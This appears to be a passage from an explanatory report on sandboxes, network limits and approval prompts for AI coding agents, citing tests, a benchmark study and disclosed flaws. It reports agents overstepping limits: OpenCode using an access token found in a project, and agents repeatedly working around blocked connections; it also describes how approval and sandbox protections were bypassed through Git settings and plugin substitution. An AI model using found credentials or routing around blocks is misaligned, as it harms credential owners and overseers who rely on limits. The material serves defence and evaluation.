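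A script error further weakened the comparison. Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without the gate, but his script always left the gate on when there was no file or when the rules file was present. The only runs without the gate used a neutral file with no rules. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs, although the service refused three of them. That rate is higher than 5 in 90, but the 10-point gap is within its margin of error of about ±12 points.

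One result hints that the file changed OpenCode's behaviour. Without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five destructive-shortcut runs. With the file, it tried to do so in only one of five, and the gate stopped it. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove an effect and plans to test it again.

The file had a clearer effect on ordinary work. Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because it applied one rule, about requests that a program might send twice, to tasks that didn't require it. The other three agents interpreted the same rule differently and lost less than 2.5 points, whereas a gate would have blocked the same requests whichever model sent them.

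But people can make mistakes with enforced limits too. Dhuri accidentally left four companies' API keys where every agent could read them, and one run printed all four.

### How much work do limits prevent?

OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex with no network access while the agent worked. Users said they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves, partly because an agent may find halfway through a job that it needs another package. OpenAI then let them allow network access for each project, either to chosen sites or to the whole internet.

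In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much such limits hinder agents. They ran 12 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, three times per task at each of three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent had administrator access and an open network. At the second, it had an ordinary user account. At the third, it still had an ordinary account, but it could reach only 205 listed sites and its own developer's service, and could write only to a few folders.

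Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. These are the results for the other 82:

| Outcome | No restrictions | Ordinary account | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Taking away administrator access lowered the score by 5.6 points, and all the remaining limits together lowered it by only another 1.8. The small second drop is encouraging for network limits, which do the most to stop leaks, though the list of 205 allowed sites was fairly generous.

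The effect of the restrictions varied a lot between agents. Across all 89 tasks, the strictest policy lowered Claude Sonnet 5's solve rate by 18.3 points and raised its running cost by 21%. Grok 4.5's solve rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its running cost rose by 167%. A company that chose an agent based on scores measured without restrictions could easily pick the wrong one for its own network.

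The limits might cause fewer failures in real projects. Terminal-Bench lets agents change anything on the machine, so its tasks often assume that they can. Davidovich and colleagues also did not allow 21 sites that the benchmark's own solutions use, whereas a company could allow the sites its work needs and install common tools beforehand. Nearly all of the extra failures were on tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the policy, so a company could test for this before running any agent. The study did not measure how many attacks the limits would stop.

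#### Agents kept looking for another way

The agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. About a quarter of the runs with complete records hit the network limit, and those runs averaged 10.5 blocked connections. In 200 restricted runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as rebuilding a missing tool from its source code or substituting different data.

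A good engineer would often rebuild a tool inside the project. But the same persistence is dangerous when the workaround involves someone else's password, as OpenCode's seven requests showed. *Permission Denied* doesn't show whether the agents would have followed a stated rule, because they saw only ordinary error messages and didn't know a policy existed.

### Approval by habit

Human approval is the weakest of these limits, because it depends on someone reading the request, and Claude Code's users approved nearly every prompt.

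One remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking, since the sandbox limits what they can do. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar approach for the company's own staff. Its network rules allow the sites OpenAI expects Codex to need, block others, and require approval only for unfamiliar ones. Users have more reason to read an approval prompt that appears twice a day than one that appears fifty times. Another remedy is to let a classifier decide, but this reintroduces errors in a model's judgement.

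An old approval can also cover more than the user intended. If a user has told Claude Code to always allow a command, that permission also covers rerunning the command outside the sandbox. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could keep trusting a project after its settings had changed. A user might approve a harmless project and later run an attacker's settings without seeing another prompt. Mindgard recommends tying approval to the content that will run and asking again whenever that content changes.

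### Harm inside the permitted area

A sandbox can restrict where an agent writes and connects, but not what the agent intends. For example, it can confine an agent to the folder of a company's invoicing program, but it can't detect a security flaw in the date code the agent adds there. The flaw does its damage later, when the company runs the program on its own servers with full network access.

Anthropic warns that allowing access to a site as broad as GitHub can also create a path for leaks. Many projects need GitHub, but an attacker can open an account there too. By default, Anthropic's proxy relies on the site name that a program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to disguise its real destination.

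The best argument against relying on limits alone is that an agent with tight limits and poor judgement may leave the rest of the machine untouched but ruin the project it was asked to fix. Limits suit harms that someone can describe in advance by file, site or account. To guard against harmful edits and misleading reports, the company still needs a model that behaves well and someone who reviews its work.

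### When nobody asks the model

All of these protections depend on the harness enforcing them correctly. In September 2026, researchers published flaws that let an attacker's code run before the model or the user could intervene. Refusal can't help in such cases because the harness runs the code without any input from the model.

The first group of flaws involved Git, which most developers use to track changes to a project. A project's Git settings can name a program for Git to run, and many coding agents run Git as soon as they start. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found eight such flaws in seven agents. The program named in the settings ran outside the sandbox, with no approval prompt. In Claude Code, it ran before the user had accepted the prompt to trust the project.

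The risk comes from projects received as files, for example in an archive from a client. Running `git clone` creates fresh settings instead of copying the attacker's. Heaton found no reports of real attacks.

OpenAI fixed the problem in Codex 0.131.0, and the developers of Cursor and another agent, goose, also released fixes. Anthropic fixed one route in Claude Code 2.1.196, but when Manifold retested on September 1, a second route was still open, and so were the flaws in Hermes, Qwen Code and Grok Build. Anthropic had already changed Claude Code's startup in November 2025 to prevent this kind of problem, but a later version reintroduced it. Users can turn off the Git feature that causes most of the flaws.

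Plugin4Shell, the plugin flaw mentioned earlier, bypassed the marketplaces' reviews. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin could substitute other code, and the victim didn't have to click anything. The fix is to compare the installed code with the reviewed version and stop if they differ. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the disclosure by the company that found the flaw, says no marketplace can fix it, so users have to update their agents.

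Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 include the fix. As of September 21, Microsoft had not released one for GitHub Copilot, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the tool. People with paid API keys could still use Gemini CLI in October, when Dhuri ran his tests.

Claude Code's sandbox wouldn't have contained an attack through the Git flaws, because it covers only the commands that Claude runs, and here the harness itself started the program. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. An attacker's code would then normally reach only what the user had put inside, not the rest of the computer. What's inside can still be valuable. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without Codex's own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login credentials.
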